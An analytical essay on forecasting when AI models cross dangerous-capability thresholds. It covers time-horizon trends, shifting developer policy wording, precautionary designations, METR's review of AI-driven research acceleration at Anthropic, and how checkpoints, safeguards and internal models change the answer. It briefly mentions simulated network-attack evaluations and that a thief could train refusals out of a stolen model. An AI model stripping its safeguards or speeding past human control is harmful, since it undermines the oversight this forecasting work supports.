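The same problem affects any forecast that ties a dangerous ability to an amount of training compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a tenfold saving in compute brings the ability forward by about 17 months. The largest runs also stopped producing the best models. Growing fivefold a year, they would have become about 56 times larger in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but Epoch AI found that most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

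These are estimates, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and they cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale the new methods. Training compute may therefore become a useful predictor again, but a forecaster would have to re-estimate how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

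### The UK institute's changing estimate

AISI's hacking trend is the clearest case in a dangerous field. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. If a threshold is five doublings away, models would cross it in 40 months at the first rate and in about 23 at the second. Three months of new evidence and analysis thus moved the forecast by almost a year and a half. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

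AISI had checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model by refitting the line with each model left out in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the same threshold 20 to 25 months away. The fit therefore didn't depend heavily on any single model, but this range doesn't measure how far the next model might land from the line. All the models came from the same period, so leaving one out can't show what happens when the pace changes. The next two models would have surprised a forecaster who treated 4.1 to 5.0 months as the full uncertainty.

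AISI called its exponential curve an imperfect model, not a prediction, and didn't claim to know whether the two AI models marked an isolated jump or were part of a faster trend.

Mythos Preview was far above the trend in hacking but close to the existing trend in software. AISI calculated from METR's software tasks that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos included. METR's shortage of long tasks probably doesn't explain the difference, since Mythos's 80% horizon on those tasks was about three hours, well within the range METR can test. Hacking may have sped up more than programming in general, in which case a forecaster can't safely use one field's doubling time for the other.

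### Checking a forecast against METR's figures

In METR's original paper on time horizons, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's current tasks, about 8.1 doublings short of 16 hours. Models would reach 16 hours in October 2027 if each doubling took 207 days, or just under seven months, and in February 2026 if each took 131 days. METR measured "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview in March 2026.

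The 131-day forecast looks excellent, but nobody could have made it in 2023, because METR fitted that rate in January 2026 to models that covered nearly the whole period. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and is the strongest model in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Sixteen hours is three times as long, or about 1.6 doublings.

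| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Forecast date for 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | October 2026 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | April 2026 |

All three dates are later than March 2026, and the trend fitted to the most recent models came closest. One uncertain measurement isn't enough to tell which trend is right, though. The confidence interval for Mythos starts at 8.5 hours, and the 131-day trend reaches that level in February 2026.

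The trend fitted to the most recent data gave the best forecast here because the change in pace lasted. If the models of 2024 and 2025 had been a temporary burst, the 89-day trend would have given the worst forecast of the three.

### One jump or a new slope?

Suppose the next two models are both twice as good as the trend predicts. The cause may be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace. In that case the trend line moves up by one doubling, and the forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time. If the slope has changed, the forecast error grows with each doubling left before the threshold.

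To tell these apart, a forecaster has to check whether later models keep pulling further away from the old line. A simple calculation shows how many models that takes. Assume that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, that leading models come out at regular intervals, and that each one lands randomly above or below the true trend. Let $s$ be the typical size of that scatter in doublings and $d$ the extra doublings per release after the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the new slope, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the forecaster needs the smallest number of releases $n$ for which

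$$\sqrt{\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}} \ge \frac{2.8\,s}{d}$$

The left side grows quickly with $n$ because a larger $n$ means more models after the change, and the later ones are further from the old line. Thirteen reasoning models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 21 months from September 2024, so one release every two months is a reasonable assumption. The table shows how many releases are needed after the change.

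| True change in doubling time | Scatter of 15% | Scatter of 32% | Scatter of 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months to 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 months to 4.7 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 4.7 months to 2.4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the doubling time falls from 8 months to 4.7 and scatter is 32%, a forecaster needs eight releases, or about 16 months, to detect the change. By then the time horizon has grown more than tenfold, compared with fourfold at the old pace. With two releases, the chance of detecting the change is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. AISI had two models released within weeks of each other, so it was right not to decide whether the trend had changed. Real forecasters also have to estimate the old slope and the scatter, so they need more releases than the table suggests.

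Larger changes are easier to spot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes an AI-research threshold at which a model makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. In the calculation above, a fivefold change from a 4.7-month doubling time would show up after two releases, even with 32% scatter. But a gradual acceleration could escape notice if the forecaster kept updating the trend, so the paper recommends comparing progress with a fixed period. If progress speeds up by 30% a year, it is always 1.3 times as fast as the year before, but in the third year it passes twice the speed of the starting year.

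Combining many tests also helps by reducing the scatter. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated a doubling in the pace of progress and could detect it about three months after it began. They simulated only a single change of slope, so they didn't test how quickly the method could tell such a change from a jump.

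Researchers who look for a break in existing data face a similar limit. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, scanned the release dates of leading models for the best place to split its trend in two, and found a break in December 2025. The method needs at least three models on each side, so it can't find a break until three more leading models have come out after it. Trying many dates and keeping the best one also makes it easier to find a break by chance, so the evidence has to be stronger.

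Even the 2024 acceleration is hard to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to the scores of 17 leading models and found that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year in April 2024. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the pace could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines fitted better than one in about 80% of resampled datasets, on a measure that penalises extra complexity. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

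The whole interval falls before the first reasoning model came out. An online post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, makes the same objection about METR's data. Its fit puts the break in February or March 2024, and several models without reasoning training already lie on the faster trend.

The way these lines are fitted may explain much of the mismatch. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet at the break. If reasoning training caused a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, connected lines can only fit the jump if the steeper line starts too early. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning training, and the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points higher in September 2024. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, so a jump in September could produce an apparent break seven months earlier. The jump doesn't account for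 the models without reasoning training that were already on the faster trend, so other improvements probably contributed.

### Will the faster pace last?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The main argument for a slowdown is that developers could scale up reasoning training quickly only because they started small. Tripling post-training compute raises the total by 2% if post-training starts at 1% of the total, but doubles the total if it starts at half. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected such growth to last not much more than a year. After that, reasoning training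 could grow only about as fast as the overall compute budget.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They also fitted a model in which total ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, and in that model reasoning gains start to level off in June 2026. If successive technologies each follow an S-curve, their product can look exponential for years, but it flattens when no new technology arrives.

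The simple S-curve was already wrong when the paper came out. It begins to slow around June 2025, when METR's best horizons were between 94 and 109 minutes. An S-curve is at half its maximum when it begins to slow, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours, but in December 2025 METR had measured Opus 4.5 at almost five hours on the same tasks. METR warns that fitting an S-curve to early, exponential-looking data makes the ceiling extremely sensitive to small changes. Ge and colleagues' two-part model was also too low. It matched METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, but Mythos was far above that trend by March. However, they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. Their broader point still holds, since a forecaster can't learn from a trend line whether developers will find another method as good as reasoning training.

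Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained a steady 14 index points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That pace continued for about nine months after Epoch AI's warning, which rules out a slowdown beginning in early 2026 but not one in 2027. No model set a new record between 9 June and 1 September 2026, but that isn't evidence of a slowdown, because there were longer gaps in late 2024 and early 2025.

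Epoch AI projects a leading score of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Because the trend rises 14 points a year, the interval runs from about three months behind the trend to about five months ahead. This range assumes the trend stays linear, so it doesn't account for the chance of another change in training methods.

The third possibility is that AI itself speeds up AI research. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued in lectures in late 2026 that this will probably bring much faster gains within a year or two. METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic supports his argument. According to the website Globaia, METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The public index showed no such change by June 2026. The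 acceleration may have been confined to Anthropic or to models that outsiders couldn't yet test. In either case, a forecaster who relied on public scores would learn of it late.

### Curves that assume ever faster growth

Some forecasters build acceleration into the curve itself. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the previous, then $n$ doublings take

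$$T_n = D \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero, and the total time approaches $D/(1-r)$. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and $r = 0.9$, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The limit of 45 months doesn't depend on where the AI starts. A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, that would take more than 13 years. On the accelerating curve it takes 44 months, and the horizon becomes infinite one month later. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the forecaster's choice of $D$ and $r$.

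There are reasons to expect some acceleration. AI may speed up research, and a person who can do a one-month project may need few extra skills to do a two-month one. The AI Futures Project used the curve only until AI could replace human programmers, and later revised the model. But Fithian analyzed METR's tasks and found that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes, so there is no sign yet that longer tasks get easier for AI in this way.

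A single change of pace can also be mistaken for steady acceleration. Suppose horizons double twice a year for two years and then four times a year for two years. A forecaster who treats this as a single lasting change expects four doublings a year from then on, and puts a threshold 12 doublings away at 36 months. Another, who fits a steadily rising rate to the same four years, expects 5 doublings next year, 5.8 the year after and 6.6 the year after that, which puts the threshold 26 months away.

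In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight shapes of growth to older models and checked how well each predicted newer ones, mainly over the following six months. Separate lines for models with and without reasoning training did best on three of four measures. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, including one that becomes infinite at a finite date.

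The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning training, so it could easily miss a real change. Still, forecasters have less reason to apply the faster slope to dangers that depend on skills developers can't easily train for, which may include many laboratory skills.

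## Does a threshold keep its meaning until it is judged?

A threshold's meaning often changes before it is judged, and that change can matter as much as an error in the starting level or the pace. In 2026, well-informed people read Anthropic's AI-research threshold so differently that some thought the company's models might have crossed it by July, others that they had crossed it by early November, and others that they had not crossed it at all.

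A developer can change what a threshold means in three ways between the forecast and the verdict. It may rewrite the text, apply the same text with different tests, or change the standard of proof. A developer changes the standard of proof if, for instance, it treats a model as over the threshold when nobody can rule that out, instead of waiting until somebody has shown it. Any of these changes can make a forecast of the verdict wrong, even if the forecaster predicted the models' abilities perfectly.

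### Rewriting the text

Anthropic has rewritten its AI-research threshold several times. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, referred only loosely to models that could act on their own. The October 2024 version named two abilities: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and dramatically speeding up AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds. The entry-level threshold was the next one to be judged when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and placed the model in a "gray zone". Later that month, Anthropic published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

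Under the version in force since July 2026, Zinner writes, a model crosses the automation threshold only if it could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at a comparable price, a much higher bar than matching an entry-level researcher. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic surveyed 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, the next leading model after Opus 4.6. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the staff. In November, it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing all its researchers. A 2025 forecast that AI would match an entry-level researcher by the end of 2026 may therefore turn out to be right, but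 the policy no longer requires Anthropic to judge whether it did.

The baseline for the pace of progress changed too. Anthropic used to measure a doubling of that pace against the 2018–2024 rate. It now compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. On Epoch AI's public index, for example, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in 2024. Doubling the slower rate gives about 17 points a year, which models had almost reached before AI was doing much of the research. Doubling the faster rate gives 31. Epoch AI's index isn't Anthropic's measure and doesn't cover the same years, so these numbers only show how much rewording a baseline can change a threshold.

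Rewriting a policy can also change what happens after a threshold is crossed. The February version dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. A forecast of when the threshold will be crossed is therefore no longer a rough forecast of a possible pause, as it was before February.

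### Keeping the text and changing the tests

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped most of its saturated automated tests and relied on a staff survey. The threshold's wording stayed the same, but the kind of evidence used to judge it changed. A forecaster who had extrapolated the old test scores was predicting something Anthropic no longer used to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) raised another problem with the evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey about replacing researchers would not detect that speedup. Anthropic now also estimates the pace of progress directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

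That estimate has changed too. According to Zvi, Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR then estimated 1.9 with unreleased models included. The wording of the threshold did not change during this time. With the threshold at 2, small changes in the data can determine whether it is judged to have been met.

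### From "shown" to "cannot be ruled out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the protections because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had not determined that the model had crossed it.

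In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. OpenAI did this for biology in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent, and for hacking on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that field.

When a developer designates a threshold as reached only as a precaution, the outcome is weaker evidence of how well forecasters judged AI's ability. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's biological risk level would rise to High. It did, but OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way that level describes. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that respondents underestimated AI's ability, since they may have underestimated OpenAI's caution instead.

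Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some model will reach a threshold this year. Suppose also that the developer will designate a model as having reached it 90% of the time if one has, and 30% of the time, as a precaution, if none has. The chance of a designation is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%, about twice the chance that a model reaches the threshold. If a designation comes, the chance that a model has really reached the threshold is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%.

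The date on which a threshold counts as crossed also depends on the standard of proof. With a four-month doubling time, the 160-hour threshold was about 12 to 26 months away, based on METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the date for each standard of proof, assuming that later models will have intervals of the same relative width.

| Standard of proof | What has to reach 160 hours | Months until crossing |
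|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rule it out | Top of the interval | about 12 |
| More likely than not | Best estimate | about 20 |
| Testers have shown it | Bottom of the interval | about 26 |

The models, the trend and the threshold are the same in all three rows. A forecast based on the best estimate but judged by precautionary designations will be about eight months too late. Worse tests increase the error. If a saturated test doubles the top of the interval, the precautionary date moves four months earlier even though no model has improved.

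OpenAI's top cyber level, Critical, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra on 7 August 2026 and confirmed it on 1 September. If a forecasting question had asked whether a model would reach Critical by the end of August, the answer would have been yes if failing to rule it out counted, and no if confirmation was required. The two dates were 25 days apart, so a forecaster working in years could ignore the difference. Anthropic applied its biological threshold to Opus 4 as a precaution and did not later show that the model had crossed it, so the size of that gap is unknown.

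### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

All three kinds of change affect Anthropic's AI-research threshold. Besides the automation route, the July 2026 policy has a route based on the pace of progress, which doesn't depend on any particular model. Anthropic meets the threshold by this route if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace, AI's automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. A doubling caused only by more staff or compute wouldn't count.

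In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The company then let METR check this claim, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw internal scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

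METR's main public result was a 1.9-fold acceleration in scores on Anthropic's index since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's own judgement allowed for a wider range, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3-fold or 3-fold compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

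The estimated acceleration is 1.9, just short of a doubling, but the true figure could be 2 or more. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution puts the chance of that between a third and three fifths, depending on the distribution's shape. The baseline may also be too low, because METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. If an earlier stretch had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

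People could also disagree about attribution. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Someone who reads the threshold as "AI doubles the pace" would say it had not been met. But Anthropic's wording requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration, and 80% is clearly substantial.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that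 the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

METR also examined the August claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. This is less than a factor of two, as Anthropic had claimed, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models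 had not crossed the threshold by then.

### Cotra's reading and Anthropic's

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report and the July policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her conclusion requires treating "about twice" as twice and trusting METR's redacted reasons for crediting AI.

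She also argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights these two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour:

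$$\text{algorithmic speed-up} = \sqrt{\text{labour speed-up}}$$

Tripling algorithmic progress would therefore take nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. That is close to the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported, but METR considers the informal polls behind that figure very weak evidence, and Cotra stresses that her own estimate is very uncertain.

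The same model shows why Anthropic distinguishes the pace of progress from productivity. Doubling researchers' output would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 and total progress by a factor of only about 1.2. If the threshold refers to productivity, it was crossed early. Staff estimated a doubling in February. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter. He based this on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, and assumed that the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his calculation.

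Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November it warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. On 9 November Anthropic concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model fell short of the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models.

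| Reading of the threshold | When Anthropic's AI crossed it |
|---|---|
| Researchers are twice as productive | February 2026, by the median staff estimate |
| Progress has plausibly doubled | By 15 July, according to METR |
| Progress has roughly doubled | By early November, according to Cotra |
| Anthropic expects progress to double | 10 November, according to Anthropic |
| The newest released model meets the threshold | Not by 9 November, according to Anthropic |
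| A model can replace all research staff | Not close by 9 November, according to Anthropic |

A forecaster who had named October 2026 would be late, early or very nearly right, depending on the row.

### Learning, or moving the target?

Some reinterpretations are improvements. People write thresholds years before they know what the dangerous ability will look like, so they should change a definition that turns out to miss the danger. The new reading should fit the original harm better than the old one did. Anthropic is worried about AI progress that outruns human control, so it makes sense to count progress instead of productivity. Doubling productivity might barely change the pace of progress. It also makes sense to compare with the fastest earlier stretch, because otherwise a burst of progress that had little to do with AI would count as a crossing.

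Anthropic's change of its threshold from the work of an entry-level researcher to that of the whole research staff is harder to judge. Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same month that Opus 4.6 came close enough to the old threshold for the company to call its position a gray zone. A company preparing to sell shares also has commercial reasons to care about the wording. On the other hand, METR objected that research could speed up a great deal before full automation, which supports putting more weight on the pace of progress. A model that can do a junior researcher's work also may not speed up the whole company much. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change if its best model had been far below the old threshold. A developer could remove most of the suspicion by judging its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing the results.

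The determination of 10 November applied the July policy without changing it, because the policy already allowed Anthropic to act on what it expected. There is a good reason to allow this: by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will put its safeguards in place late. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

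A verdict based on expectation is itself a forecast. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when, so nobody can later show that the forecast was wrong. An expected crossing would be much easier to learn from if the developer published a date and a number with it.

### Writing a question that survives

A forecast question about a company's threshold should quote the clause and give the date of the policy version. Otherwise, "Will Anthropic reach its AI-research threshold by 2027?" refers to whatever the policy contains on the day the forecast is judged. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked whether AI would start to make as much progress every year as it had in the past three years, which it defined as the period from before ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5. This reference point works well because rewording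 a company's policy can't change it.

Fixed words still leave room for judgement, so the question also has to name a judge and a test. Here are two questions that look alike:

- Will Anthropic state in a public document, before the end of 2026, that it has met the pace-of-progress clause of its July 2026 policy?
- Will METR publish, before the end of 2026, a central estimate that scores on Anthropic's index are growing at least twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025?

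The answer to the first question became yes on 10 November. METR's estimate five days earlier was 1.9, too low for a yes to the second. Both are good questions, but the first is about a company's declaration and the second is about a measurement. A forecaster who wants to know about ability should ask the second and state in advance whether the central estimate or the bottom of the interval has to reach two. Redwood Research similarly had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before it could give a probability for Anthropic's forecast.

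Finally, the question needs a fallback in case the judge publishes nothing, the developer deletes the threshold or the test saturates. The second question could fall back on Epoch AI's public index, and then on a panel of named people who would apply the quoted text. Cancelling the question should be the last resort, because developers may be more likely to retire a threshold or a test when models get close to it. Suppose forecasters give ten events a 50% chance each, and five of them happen. If two of those five questions are cancelled because the developer changed its policy, the record contains three events out of eight, or 38%. The forecasters then seem to have overestimated the pace of AI progress, even though their probabilities were exactly right.

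## Which AI system counts as having crossed?

The phrase "AI reaches the threshold" doesn't specify which AI, and the choice can move the date by most of a year. At any moment, a leading developer has unfinished models, finished models that only its staff can use, and products with filters. Other people build software around those products, and some companies publish models that anyone can download and change.

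The table lists the systems a forecaster might mean. Theft means someone copies the model from its developer, internal use means the developer's own work with the model, and public misuse means harm caused by people who can buy or download it.

| System | Most relevant risk | Can outsiders observe the crossing? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model without safeguards | Theft | Only if the developer or an invited tester publishes results |
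| Product as sold | Public misuse | Yes, any customer can test it |
| Unreleased internal model | Internal use, theft | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Intermediate checkpoint (a saved version from partway through development) | Internal use, theft | Almost never |
| Model with an outside scaffold | Public misuse | Only when someone publishes the scaffold or attacks with it |
| Many agents working together | Internal use, misuse by well-funded groups | Partly, because few outsiders can afford tests on that scale |
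| Open-weight model that anyone can modify | Public misuse | Yes at release, but private modifications stay hidden |

The scaffold alone can determine the result, as it did when Anthropic tested how much Opus 4.6 could speed up code. A group of agents can also succeed at a task that one agent usually fails, as can one agent given repeated attempts. Developers can run much larger groups than outsiders. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, loosely estimates that the compute behind companies' own use of AI is 10,000 times what the public uses.

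### Two checkpoints of one model

Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a later checkpoint of the same model completed it in six of ten. If the threshold were completing the attack at least half the time, only the later checkpoint would have crossed it, although both have the same model name.

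Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. A second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", provides stronger evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the later checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new release.

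METR's time horizon estimate for Mythos, at least 16 hours, also applies to only one version of the model. METR's public tracker lists that version as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so the estimate may be too low for later checkpoints. Testers who get a model before its release may measure a weaker version than the one customers use or thieves could steal, and forecasts based on their results would then predict the crossing too late.

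### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. In Kassianik and colleagues' hacking tests, Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored 0%. That score shows what a customer would get from the same prompts, but it is almost useless for judging the risk if the model were stolen, because a thief could remove the refusals through further training.

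Government testers deal with this by switching safeguards off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, compared leading American models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With their safeguards disabled, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of "The Last Ones" on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

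The American models are well ahead in raw ability, but a criminal using the ordinary products might get the most hacking help from Kimi K3. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack the network.

A product can also move back below a threshold if its developer tightens the filters, even though the underlying model is as capable as before. A forecast about products therefore has to specify whether a temporary crossing counts.

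Outsiders usually need a developer's help to test its closed models (those it keeps on its own computers) without safeguards. For a June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

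### Models that only the developer has

Counting unreleased models can change the apparent pace of progress as well as the level. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which made the single-jump interpretation much harder to defend.

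The Indian Express lists three recent internal models behind the higher estimate. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives scores from METR's appendix. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, which are both public.

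Model 4 leads Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points on Anthropic's index. At 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch AI's public index, that is about three and a half months of progress. At twice that pace, it is less than two months. This conversion is rough because the two indexes may not have quite the same scale.

For a threshold about AI research, the internal model matters most because the developer's researchers use it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from their most capable internal model as they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

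A forecaster who uses METR's time horizon chart to date when a company's internal model crossed a threshold will tend to date it too late. METR adds a model to the chart only once the model is public, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. After its May 2026 update, the chart still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models.

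Company reports don't give the public a full picture. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

Mixing public and internal models in one trend can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer releases each model three months after training ends, and its models' scores rise steadily by 14 points a year. A forecaster dates the older models by their release and the newest, unreleased one by the end of its training. The newest model then appears 3.5 points above the line. Measured over one year, the pace looks like 17.5 points instead of 14, so the forecast date is too early. Dating every model by the end of its training would fix this,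 but outsiders often don't know those dates.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. A forecaster who still adds the 2025 lag to the date when closed models are expected to cross a threshold will therefore put the open-weight crossing two to three months too late.

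AISI estimates how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an older closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them.

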